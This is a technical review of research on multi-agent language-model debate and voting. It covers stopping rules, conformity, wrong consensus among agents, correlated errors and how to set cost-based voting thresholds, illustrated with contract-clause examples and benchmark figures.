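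They also give a proof that answers never get worse from round to round, which assumes that an agent can always match the best solution it sees. To test this assumption, they let a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, read the reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. The weak model's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 3% to 54.4%, which they take as support.

But DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70% of those problems. If the assumption had held, the weak model would have solved at least 70%. On at least 15% of the problems, the weak model saw a correct solution and still answered wrongly. The assumption often holds, but the proof works only if it always holds.

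The proof that the system eventually produces an answer also has a gap, because it covers only the basic procedure, without the extra conditions on support and stability. With α set to 2, three agents that stick to three different answers will never satisfy the rule, and neither will agents that keep switching. A designer still has to set a limit on rounds, and raising α or β makes a group more likely to reach that limit.

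A stable answer can also be wrong. The GPT-4o jurors who began at 11–1 would have satisfied a rule that required eight matching votes three times in a row. Pitre and colleagues found that wrong initial majorities usually stay wrong, which suggests that waiting longer often won't expose the mistake.

### Collecting votes until the lead is large enough

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method from the 1940s, gives a more exact rule for when to stop. Suppose a company keeps asking new agents whether a clause is valid. Each agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the clause is equally likely to be valid or invalid before any agent answers. The company wants at most a 5% chance of error either way.

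Each "valid" vote multiplies the odds that the clause is valid by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, and each "invalid" vote divides them by the same amount. The company can stop when the odds reach 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, in either direction. A lead of three votes gives odds of only (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, but a lead of four gives (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6. The company therefore stops when either side leads by four votes, whether the count is 4–0 or 9–5.

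This rule is right 96.7% of the time and uses about nine votes on average. An ordinary majority vote needs 19 agents to be right as often. The rule saves votes on easy runs, in which the lead builds up quickly.

The 5% limit holds only if the assumptions do. If a clause is so confusing that agents do no better than a coin toss, one side will still get four votes ahead, after 16 votes on average, and half the time it will be the wrong side. If the wording misleads 70% of agents, the rule returns the wrong verdict about 97% of the time. If the agents copy each other, four matching votes may be no more evidence than one. The rule reliably reaches a decision even when its assumptions fail, so the company gets wrong verdicts rather than a stalled committee.

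*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts Wald's test to debates, where agents influence each other, so their votes aren't independent. After each round, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' positions align. The test then assesses whether the ratings so far look more like those of a debate that has converged or one that hasn't. It adds up the logarithms of the odds, so the 19-to-1 threshold becomes a total of +2.94 or −2.94.

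In one of Morandi's worked settings, a rating of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total, which stops the debate at once. A rating of 0.70 adds only 2.14, so a second such rating is needed to stop the debate. A rating of 0.20 subtracts 3.93 and stops the debate with a finding of no consensus. If the total crosses neither threshold within eight rounds, the program returns the best answer available and marks the run as capped.

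Morandi first ran simulations, in which debates ended after 2.4 to 2.6 rounds on average instead of a fixed five. He chose the rating distributions to produce roughly those round counts, so the reduction isn't evidence about real debates.

He then tested the method on real models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. For this test, he set the distributions using debates that had ended in right and wrong answers, so the program checked for signs of correctness as well as agreement. He used about 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

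| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 32 |
| GSM8K | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4 |

On GSM8K, the sequential test nearly always stopped after one round, so it used much less computation than a five-round debate. On MMLU, it ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. The judge's ratings averaged 0.95 for debates that ended in wrong answers and 0.93 for those that ended in correct ones, so they were almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

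A single vote without debate used the least computation on both benchmarks, and none of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The questions were too easy for the models, so the results can't show whether the sequential test can improve on a plain vote. The easy questions also weaken the set-up of the test, because they left few wrong verdicts to learn from. Morandi used only 40 questions per benchmark to learn what the ratings look like. At these accuracy rates, about two of the MMLU debates and perhaps none or one of the GSM8K debates would have ended wrongly.

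Morandi argues that this preliminary step is useful by itself, because a developer who finds the same ratings for right and wrong debates learns that the judge can't tell them apart. That seems correct, as long as the developer has enough wrong debates to compare.

### Calling in fresh voters

When a debate is stuck, a designer can bring in agents that haven't taken part in it. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with two agents running on different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. If their first answers match, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, the agents debate, and the system checks for deadlocks, in which both keep their conflicting answers, and exchanges, in which they swap answers and so still disagree. If either pattern occurs twice in a row, or the debate reaches its round limit, the system ends the debate and calls in five new agents.

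Some of the new agents answer the question from scratch, while a larger group reviews a summary of the debate. Then they all vote. If the agents working from scratch all give the same answer, their votes count for more, because they reached it without seeing the earlier arguments.

Liu and colleagues measured correctness at each stage. On MMLU, the results were:

| How the system reached its answer | Share of questions | Accuracy |
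|---|---|---|
| The first two answers matched | 80.12% | 92.16% |
| The two agents agreed during the debate | 14.31% | 64.29% |
| Fresh agents voted | 5.57% | 62.20% |

Removing the fresh vote lowered overall accuracy on MMLU from 86.30% to 85.28%. The vote affects only 5.57% of questions, so the drop implies that it raises accuracy on those questions by about 18 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the vote raised accuracy from 51.52% to 54.04%, or five more correct answers.

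Raising the limit on debate rounds from four to six left accuracy unchanged on MMLU and lowered it to 50.00% on GPQA-Diamond. When Liu and colleagues had the five new agents debate instead of vote, accuracy was similar on MMLU, where the system used more than twice as much text, and slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond.

The fresh vote ends the deadlock, but 38% of its verdicts are wrong. If a lawyer again charges €200 per undecided clause and a wrong verdict costs €400, the fresh vote costs the company about €151 per clause on average, so the company should use it. If a wrong verdict costs €1,000, the average rises to €378, and the company should pay the lawyer instead. The two options cost the same when a wrong verdict costs about 2.6 times the lawyer's fee.

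The user would need to know which stage produced the verdict. If the system returns all its answers in the same form, the user can't tell whether an answer came from a stage that is right 62% of the time or one that is right 92% of the time. The first stage also produces nearly half of all the wrong verdicts, because it handles so many questions. No fresh voter checks these errors, because the program stops when the answers match.

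### Voting on a merged proposal

The remedies so far mostly involve choosing among existing answers. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) instead have a moderator write a new proposal. In their experiment, three agents debated a moral dilemma from the standpoints of the decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party.

Each agent stated a position, replied to the others and restated its view. The moderator wrote a compromise, and each agent could accept it, accept it with changes or reject it. The moderator then wrote a second proposal that addressed all the requested changes, and the agents voted yes or no on it.

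Suppose a committee of agents must decide whether a city should close a shopping street to cars. The agent speaking for shopkeepers might ask for deliveries before ten in the morning, and the one speaking for disabled residents might ask for parking at both ends. A proposal that includes both requests may satisfy agents who would have argued indefinitely over whether to close the street or leave it open.

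All three agents accepted the second proposal in 95% of debates. Cooper and Velásquez describe the situation before the vote as "a 6% debate standoff", apparently meaning that only 6% of debates had reached full consensus. Agents rejected the proposal in 1.6% of individual votes. With three votes per debate, that is about one rejection for each failed debate, so debates typically failed because a single agent rejected the proposal. In a repeat with 30 dilemmas and two models, no agent rejected the final proposal.

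The change in voting options may explain part of the increase. In the first vote, an agent that wanted one more change could say so, but in the second it had to choose yes or no, so some agents may have voted yes to a proposal they still wanted to amend. A yes-or-no vote could be a sensible way to settle minor objections when a committee has to act, but the switch makes the comparison between the two votes less informative.

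Cooper and Velásquez take the acceptances as evidence that agents revise their positions once someone has dealt with their objections. But agents might instead accept almost anything a moderator presents as a compromise. Researchers could test this by having agents vote on a proposal that claims to address their objections but doesn't.

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the experiment measured only agreement. Agreement is a reasonable measure when the question is how to balance people's interests, because if everyone can accept a plan, that is some reason to think it's a good one. It is a poor measure for factual questions. If a company asks whether a contract clause it has signed is valid, a moderator might propose "valid if both parties sign an amendment". All three agents could vote yes, and the company still wouldn't know whether the clause is valid as signed.

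## Why do agents that discuss a question agree on a wrong answer, and what prevents it?

Agents often begin a discussion with different answers and end it with the same one. Sometimes they agree because they found and corrected a mistake. Other times, an agent gave up the right answer, or the agents reinforced a mistake that most of them made at the start. A company that sees only the final agreement can't tell which happened.

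### From first answers to a wrong consensus

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied debates among three models from different developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten answer options per question. In the first round, each agent answered alone by giving a probability for every option. In each of the three later rounds, it read a summary of the previous round's reasoning and probabilities, then answered again.

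The agents disagreed in the first round on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. By the last round, they had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of these, or 23.9%. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Questions disputed at first | Share ending in wrong consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 388 | 34.8% |
| Psychology | 126 | 33.3% |
| Health | 145 | 31.7% |
| Economics | 135 | 25.9% |
| Engineering | 312 | 24.0% |
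| Chemistry | 288 | 19.1% |
| Physics | 313 | 16.0% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 12.1% |

One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that an agent can check another agent's calculation line by line, while a legal argument can sound right even when it relies on the wrong rule.

The published totals imply that at least 1,356 of the disputed questions (69%) ended in a correct consensus. But across all subjects, 586 of the 4,020 unanimous final answers (14.6%) were wrong. In law, 162 of 506 (32%) were wrong.

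Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong consensuses to social reinforcement. Their counts don't show this, because an agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded by a bad argument rather than conforming. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) separates conformity from persuasion by removing the arguments. A model answered a multiple-choice question, learned only how many peers had chosen a different option (and sometimes how confident they were), and answered again. In one run, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse after learning that three peers had all chosen it, without seeing any argument for it.

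In a real debate, this pressure begins in the second round, when agents first see each other's answers. Pitre and colleagues found that errors in the failed debates they studied peaked in that round. Individual reasoning errors became less common, while errors in reaching consensus became more common. Later rounds contained fewer new errors but more failures to repair old ones. Agents later ignored a correction in 16.5% of the debates where they had reached a premature consensus, about 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates without one.

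### What happens to the first majority

Pitre and colleagues also compared the majority answer in the first round with the group's final answer across all their debates on six benchmarks, both successful and failed. The results change somewhat without MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column below is calculated from their results for each benchmark, weighted by the number of debates.

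| First majority and final answer | All six benchmarks | MedQA | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right (recovered) | 20.7% | 56.2% | 15.1% |
| Right, then wrong (corrupted) | 3.6% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Wrong throughout | 40.6% | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| Right throughout | 35.0% | 6.8% | 39.6% |

Recoveries outnumbered corruptions by almost six to one overall, and by nearly four to one without MedQA. Including MedQA exaggerates the benefit of debate, but the benefit remains without it. Part of the imbalance arises because more groups began wrong than right. Without MedQA, about 27% of groups that began wrong recovered, and about 9% of those that began right were corrupted.

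The MedQA results are hard to believe. The first majority was right in only 7.2% of debates, which is worse than guessing on a test with four or five options, yet 63% of debates ended with the right answer. In nearly all the debates that recovered from a wrong first majority, no agent's recorded first-round answer was correct. Pitre and colleagues credit evidence-based discussion, but groups that could consult textbooks scored 64% on MedQA, about the same as the average for groups that saw only the question.

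The way first answers were recorded is a more likely cause. About half the MedQA debates contained an UNKNOWN reply, usually because the agent reasoned about the question without stating an answer. If the agents had effectively chosen an option but the program couldn't read it, a later readable answer would look like a recovery. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first majority was wrong in 93% of debates.

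Debates that began without a majority may inflate the recovery rate on the other benchmarks too. The four outcomes add up to 100%, so these debates have no category of their own. If the researchers counted them as starting wrong, some recoveries were only split groups settling on the right answer.

Ethics is the benchmark least exposed to this problem, because its questions have two possible answers and an odd number of agents can't tie unless one gives no answer. Debate on Ethics lowered the share of groups with the right answer from 70.5% to 61.5%, as groups switched from wrong to right in 3.25% of debates and from right to wrong in 12.25%. Agents may be unusually easy to talk out of moral judgements, so this loss may not carry over to other subjects.

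A correct minority usually lost. Across the six benchmarks, agents who began with the right answer against a wrong majority saw the group adopt it in 5.8% of all debates, and the group overrode a correct minority in 13.5%. The gap grew with the size of the group:

| Agents | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% |

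A larger group is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, but more agents will disagree with it. If the contract committee grew from three agents to seven, it would be more likely to include one that notices the invalid clause, but that agent would be less likely to convince the others.

### The argument that debate adds nothing to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that discussion helps. It models each agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that it saw give that answer.

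Suppose five agents judge a clause that is in fact valid. Each begins with a weight of 6 on "valid" and 4 on "invalid", so it answers "valid" 60% of the time. If three of the five say "valid", the weights become 9 and 6, and each agent's belief in "valid" stays at 60%. If four say it, the weights become 10 and 5, and the belief rises to 67%. If only one says it, the belief falls to 47%.

These changes cancel out on average. Let S be an agent's total weight, p its belief in the correct answer and N the number of agents. If all agents hold the same belief, Np of them are expected to give the correct answer, so the expected belief after a round is

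(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can move far towards the truth or away from it, but across many debates these movements cancel out.

Debate can still make the group's verdict less accurate in this model. A majority vote of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 67.5% of the time after one round. Each agent is as reliable as before, but all five now lean the same way. They are therefore more likely to be wrong together, so a vote corrects fewer of their mistakes.

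The result depends on strong assumptions. All agents start with the same belief, each sees every answer, and every answer counts equally, no matter who gives it or how good the reason is. The last assumption rules out most of the benefit people hope to get from debate. If one agent quotes a statute the others missed, a reader should give that answer more weight than an unsupported one, but agents in the model only count answers.

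Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. The average accuracy was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting scored higher than debate with both models, but with Qwen the whole gap comes from simple arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and two rounds of debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting. With Llama, voting is still about 2.5 points ahead when arithmetic is excluded.

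The arithmetic result also contradicts the theory, because debate did worse than the theory predicts. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the problems right, but the group got only 67% after five rounds. If discussion left the average belief unchanged, a group that began with a correct majority on nearly every problem shouldn't have ended up below one agent. Something in the exchange misled the agents in a way that counting answers doesn't explain.

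Debate did better in other experiments. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard form of debate on seven text benchmarks with five models, the strongest being GPT-4o-mini. It compared a two-round debate among three agents with a vote among five independent answers from the same model. Debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher with four of the models and 0.2 points lower with the fifth. Extra rounds helped little. Wang and colleagues report that debate followed by a vote beat a vote without discussion, and that accuracy levelled off after the second round. Their agents ran on three different models and read each other's reasoning, so two of the theory's assumptions didn't hold.

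The theory therefore works best as a baseline for identical agents that only count each other's answers. To get more from debate, a designer has to break one of the theory's assumptions in a way that favours the correct answer. None of these experiments supports adding rounds in the hope that the agents will reach the correct answer.

### What goes wrong in failed debates

Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and assigned each a main cause. In 65, the agents reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up during the debate but the final step didn't select it. In the remaining 18, either a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus or the discussion deteriorated into repetition or a broken format.

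Conformity in the strict sense, where a correct agent gives way, therefore explains at most 18 of the 100, fewer than people worried about peer pressure would usually expect. The figures are rough because the sample is small and distinguishing a shared mistake from conformity requires judgement.

The debates run by Pitre and colleagues show a similar pattern. About 44% of them ended in a wrong answer. In 13.5% of all debates, the group overrode a correct minority, which accounts for roughly three in ten failures. Including every debate that lost a correct majority raises that share to at most about four in ten. In most failures, therefore, no agent had the right answer at the start, so no rule for choosing among the first answers could have produced it. Errors that agents share before discussion limit voting in the same way.

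A better way of choosing an answer could prevent perhaps a sixth to two fifths of failures. Preventing the rest requires something the agents didn't have at the start, such as a fact or a calculation.

### Harmful and beneficial revisions

An obvious safeguard is to let agents revise but block the revisions that make things worse. Hu calls a revision harmful if the agent abandons a correct answer and beneficial if it starts from a wrong one. (The second group includes switches from one wrong answer to another, which do no good but also no damage.)

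Harmful revisions are hard to filter out because a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. To block an agent's change from "invalid" to "valid" as harmful, a program has to determine that the clause is invalid, which is what the company asked the committee to find out. Any filter that can separate harmful revisions from beneficial ones can therefore determine equally well whether the first answer was correct.

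How well a filter works then depends on how well a model's own signals predict whether its answer is right. Hu tested three signals on models from six families: the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigned to its words, and its internal activations. Hu measured each by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. The best signal scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the benchmark.

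A filter with a score of 0.89 is useful, but one that caught about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for revising did no better than chance. Hu also altered the internal activations of some models along the direction associated with being correct. Within the practical range, this changed how often a model revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

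Whether such a filter helps overall depends on how many revisions are harmful. In one set of 452 revisions by Qwen2.5-7B, 333 abandoned a correct answer, so blocking every revision would have saved 333 right answers and lost at most 119 corrections. But Hu made the peers always disagree with the model, so whenever the model was correct, its peers were wrong. In an ordinary group, the peers of a correct agent often agree with it, so a blanket ban on revising would lose more than it would have in this experiment.

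Hu then let groups of 6 to 24 agents revise repeatedly. Most groups that began mostly right ended right, and most that began mostly wrong ended in a wrong consensus. In a simple model of the process, the tipping point was 36% to 39% of agents correct at the start, close to the share at which the groups' outcomes changed. This is below half, perhaps because wrong agents can be divided among several options. On the hard questions where a correct minority existed, the group outvoted it 71% to 100% of the time, though there were few such questions. Adding agents didn't help, and a group of different models scored below its best member in all three runs.

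The result covers filters that use signals from the model itself. It doesn't rule out a check with independent access to the answer, such as a calculator, a test of the code or a lawyer. The peers in Hu's main experiment gave no arguments, so the experiment can't show how well agents would distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

### Giving the agents evidence they lacked

Retrieval, which lets agents look up relevant text, had the largest effect of any change that Pitre and colleagues tested. It reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two benchmarks, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 44 percentage points. Groups of three, five and seven agents answered the same questions with and without retrieval, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the drop.

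| Benchmark | Accuracy with the question only | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 32–39% | 74–78% |
| MuSiQue | 12–18% | 48–53% |

Both benchmarks ask questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a film was born. If none of the agents know who the director is, they can't work it out by discussing it. With retrieval, premature consensus also became less common overall, although it made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

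The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. On MedQA, where the models presumably knew much of the medicine already, groups with textbook retrieval did no better than groups without it. The comparison also doesn't include a single agent with retrieval. Retrieval may have helped each agent separately, with discussion adding little. If so, the company would do better to give one agent the case law than to add six more agents without it.

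Retrieval is also one of the few remedies that can reduce one failure without increasing the other. An agent that finds the relevant statute can give a correct answer instead of guessing or declining to answer. But if every agent retrieves the same outdated text, they could all make the same mistake.

### Giving correct answers more influence

If agents gave more weight to agents who are right, the average belief would no longer stay constant. In the earlier example, three of five agents said "valid" and the belief remained at 60%. If each correct answer counted double, the weights would become 12 and 6, and the belief would rise to 67%.

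The group needs a signal that is stronger for correct answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, use confidence. Ordinary stated confidence is a poor guide. In Pitre and colleagues' work, agents in debates that ended in a wrong answer were nearly as confident as agents in debates that ended in a correct one, and showing or hiding confidence made no difference to how often Hu's groups settled on a wrong answer. So Zhu and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence score from 0 to 10, rewarding high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones. They also rewarded correct final answers, so that the model would learn how much to trust other agents' scores.

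*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the model, in which each agent assesses the debate before updating its belief. If the critique gives the correct answer a larger share of the weight than the agent's current belief does, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises. The proof assumes that training produces such a critique, so it shows what training has to achieve but not how often it succeeds.

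Zhu and colleagues' other method changes how the debate begins. The program collects more first answers than it needs and picks a subset with as many different answers as possible, so the correct one is more likely to be included. Their proof that this helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises.

That assumption can fail when the agents already lean towards the truth. Suppose ten agents answer a question, and six give the correct answer while the other four each give a different wrong one. Five answers picked at random would include three correct ones on average. The most varied set of five includes only one, so the correct answer loses its majority. Selecting for variety makes more sense for hard questions, where correct answers are rare, but a program can't reliably identify those questions in advance. Zhu and colleagues report that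 their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting across six benchmarks, so the benefits seem to outweigh this risk on the questions they used.

Designers have also tried to create disagreement by assigning an agent to argue the other side. Li and colleagues tested one such method, with one agent in favour and one against. For each of the five text models, its average score was lower than that of a single agent without debate. The average fell from 66.2% to 60.1% with GPT-4o-mini and from 51.0% to 38.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. An agent told to object will do so whether or not the first answer is right, so its objection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Some of the drop may come from the method's particular prompts, since on one mathematics benchmark it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 34 points and barely affected another model of similar size.

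### Keeping the disagreement on record

Many systems pass only the agreed answer to the next agent or to the user. Information theory gives a reason to pass on the disagreement too. If someone writes a summary using only the record of a debate, the summary can't contain more information about the correct answer than the record does. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(truth; summary) ≤ I(truth; record),

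where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary loses nothing if the part it leaves out has no bearing on the truth. If dissent is more common when the group is wrong, leaving it out removes a warning that no later agent can reconstruct from the summary.

In Wang and colleagues' results, unanimous final answers were wrong 24% to 26% of the time when the agents had disagreed at first, compared with 5% to 6% when they had agreed from the start. (These are ranges because the published totals don't show which questions ended without a consensus.) Both kinds of verdict look the same in the last round. Adding the line "the agents disagreed at first" would let the user know that the risk of error is more than four times as high.

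Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their two-agent system, whose answers were much less reliable when the agents came to agree only during the debate. Hard questions probably cause both the initial disagreement and the errors, but late agreement is a useful warning whatever the cause. Wang and colleagues' method uses related signals to identify doubtful cases and hand them to a person.

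Agents also behave differently when they can see dissent. In Hu's experiments, a unanimous wrong panel produced about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. A program that reports "the others say valid" when one of them said "invalid" therefore creates pressure that the real vote wouldn't. But a divided panel may persuade fewer agents to correct a mistake, and a group that is repeatedly shown its disagreements may take longer to settle or run out of rounds.

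Preserving the dissent is only useful if somebody examines it. Pitre and colleagues recommend that a supervisor check the competing answers and their evidence instead of following the majority. In the contract case, suppose two agents say the clause is valid because both parties signed it, and the third says it is invalid because a consumer statute overrides it. A majority vote would return "valid" without checking whether the statute applies. The agents agree about the signatures, so that is the only point in dispute, and one search could settle it.

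The recommendation fits their findings, but they didn't test it, and the supervisors in their experiments didn't make groups fail less often. If the supervisor runs on a similar model and can't access the statute, it has to judge the dispute with the same knowledge as the agents involved.

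## How much does voting protect against errors that agents share?

Agents that vote without seeing each other's answers can still make the same mistake, even though they can't conform to one another. A vote corrects one agent's error only if enough of the others avoid it. The benefit of voting therefore depends on how accurate the agents are and on how often they are wrong about the same cases.

### Five agents that err independently

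Suppose five agents judge whether a clause is valid. Each is right 80% of the time, and one agent's mistake reveals nothing about whether the others are mistaken. The company can require three, four or five matching votes before it accepts either answer. Exactly j of the five agents are right with probability C(5, j) × 0.8^j × 0.2^(5−j), where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of five. Adding up the cases gives:

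| Matching votes required | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Requiring a fourth vote removes almost nine in ten wrong verdicts, but it leaves the 3–2 splits, a quarter of the clauses, undecided. In these splits, two votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is right 80% of the time, like a single agent. For every five of these clauses, the company avoids one wrong verdict and gives up four correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict costs more than five times as much as an undecided case. After a 4–1 split, the majority is right 64 times out of 65, so requiring unanimity is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict costs more than 65 times as much as an undecided case.

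If the company keeps the majority rule and adds agents, the error rate falls to 0.4% with 15 agents and 0.04% with 25. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in his jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a bound on the error. If n independent agents are each right with probability p > ½, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

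If each agent is right less than half the time, then by the same theorem, adding agents makes the majority less accurate. When each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 32% of the time with five agents and 15% of the time with 25.

### The limit on a large majority

Two committees of agents can have the same average accuracy of 80% but make different patterns of error. In one committee, each agent might have an 80% chance of being right on any given clause. In the other, all the agents might always be right about the same 80% of the clauses and always wrong about the rest. Voting removes nearly all the errors in the first committee and none in the second.

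Real committees fall somewhere in between. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe them with a model in which agent i has a hidden score on each case:

Z_i = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i.

W is the part all agents share, such as how misleading the clause is, and ε_i is specific to agent i. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' hidden scores. An agent is right if its score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so each agent is right with probability p. For p = 0.8, the cut-off is about 0.842.

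On a case where W has the value w, the agents are independent, and each is right with probability

q(w) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × w) / √(1 − ρ)).

In a very large committee, the share of correct votes will be close to q(w), so the majority is right if q(w) is above one half. That happens when w is below Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ. For any larger w, the majority is wrong. The probability of a wrong verdict therefore approaches

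Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is Φ(−1.087), or about 13.9%. A single agent is wrong 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of votes removes less than a third of its errors.

The same model also shows what happens to the committee of five when ρ is 0.6:

| Matching votes required | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 73.3% | 8.7% | 18.0% |
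| 5 | 55.0% | 3.6% | 41.4% |

The majority of five is already within about two points of the limit, so adding agents can help only a little. Stricter rules still reduce wrong verdicts, but much less than they do with independent agents. Under the unanimity rule, wrong verdicts are more than 100 times as common as in a committee of independent agents. The rule also leaves fewer cases undecided than it does with independent agents, because agents that share errors agree more often, whether they are right or wrong.

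Shared errors can also change which rule the company should use. Suppose the lawyer again charges €200 per undecided clause, but a wrong verdict costs €2,000. If the agents are independent, the company should require four matching votes. With ρ = 0.6, the majority in a 4–1 split is right only 78% of the time, so the company should require all five. Even a unanimous verdict is then wrong 6% of the time, so if a wrong verdict cost more than about 16 times the lawyer's fee, the company should send every clause to the lawyer.

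According to Aksu, a limit of this kind exists only when something the agents share can push their accuracy below one half on some cases. If the agents are right 90% of the time on easy clauses and 70% on hard ones, their errors will tend to fall on the same clauses, but the majority vote of a large group will still be right on nearly all of them. In Li and Hai's model, W can always take a value high enough to mislead most agents, so the limit is above zero whenever ρ is.

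### Measuring the correlation between hidden scores

To estimate ρ for real models, Li and Hai collected votes from 28 models on 1,557 cases with known answers. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution or a program was correct, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model voted on each case once at temperature 0, the least random setting, and three times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes.

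For pairs of downloadable models from different families, the average hidden-score correlation was about 0.58 on cases the models should have accepted and 0.60 on cases they should have rejected. The example's value of 0.6 is therefore realistic, but pairs varied widely, with the middle 90% of estimates running from about 0.24 to 0.85. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a very large committee would be wrong in 4% of its verdicts at the low end of that range and 18% at the high end.

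Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking a majority of three such votes barely improved the results.

These averages leave out pairs in which a model accepted or rejected nearly everything, because its votes then vary too little to estimate ρ. Many of those models were close to guessing, so the averages best describe the models that were better at telling what to accept from what to reject.

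### Choosing a threshold by cost

Li and Hai's committees couldn't end undecided, because they rejected any proposal with fewer than k approvals. Raising k therefore replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Their measure of loss is

share of good proposals rejected + κ × share of bad proposals accepted.

The weight κ combines how common the two kinds of proposal are with what the mistakes cost:

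κ = (share of bad proposals × cost of accepting one) / (share of good proposals × cost of rejecting one).

Suppose half of all clauses are invalid and accepting an invalid clause costs ten times as much as rejecting a valid one, so κ is 10. Among five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time, three approvals are four times as likely for a valid clause as for an invalid one, and four approvals are 64 times as likely. The company should accept a clause when this ratio exceeds κ, so it should require four approvals. If only one clause in eleven were invalid and the costs stayed the same, κ would fall to 1 and three approvals would be enough.

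Li and Hai tested this approach with committees of three to nine agents and values of κ from 0.25 to 4. They chose thresholds using half the cases and measured the loss on the other half:

| How the committee set its threshold | Loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| By cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

More than four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for costs. Adding the correlations reduced the loss by another 1.73 units (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). A company that has to prioritise should therefore estimate the costs of its mistakes first.

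All three losses are high. A company could ignore the votes and always accept or always reject, whichever gave the lower loss for the given κ. Its average loss would then be 75, if the five values of κ count equally. The best voting rule reduced that loss by only a third.

Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than divided approval when errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Suppose five agents vote on clauses, half of which are invalid. One invalid clause in ten fools every agent, and the agents otherwise judge independently with 80% accuracy. A clause that all five approve is then valid 77% of the time, while a clause that only four approve is valid almost 99% of the time, because the one objection shows that the clause doesn't fool everyone. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlations for good and bad proposals were nearly equal,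 so this is a possibility to check for rather than a common pattern.

### How many independent votes a committee is worth

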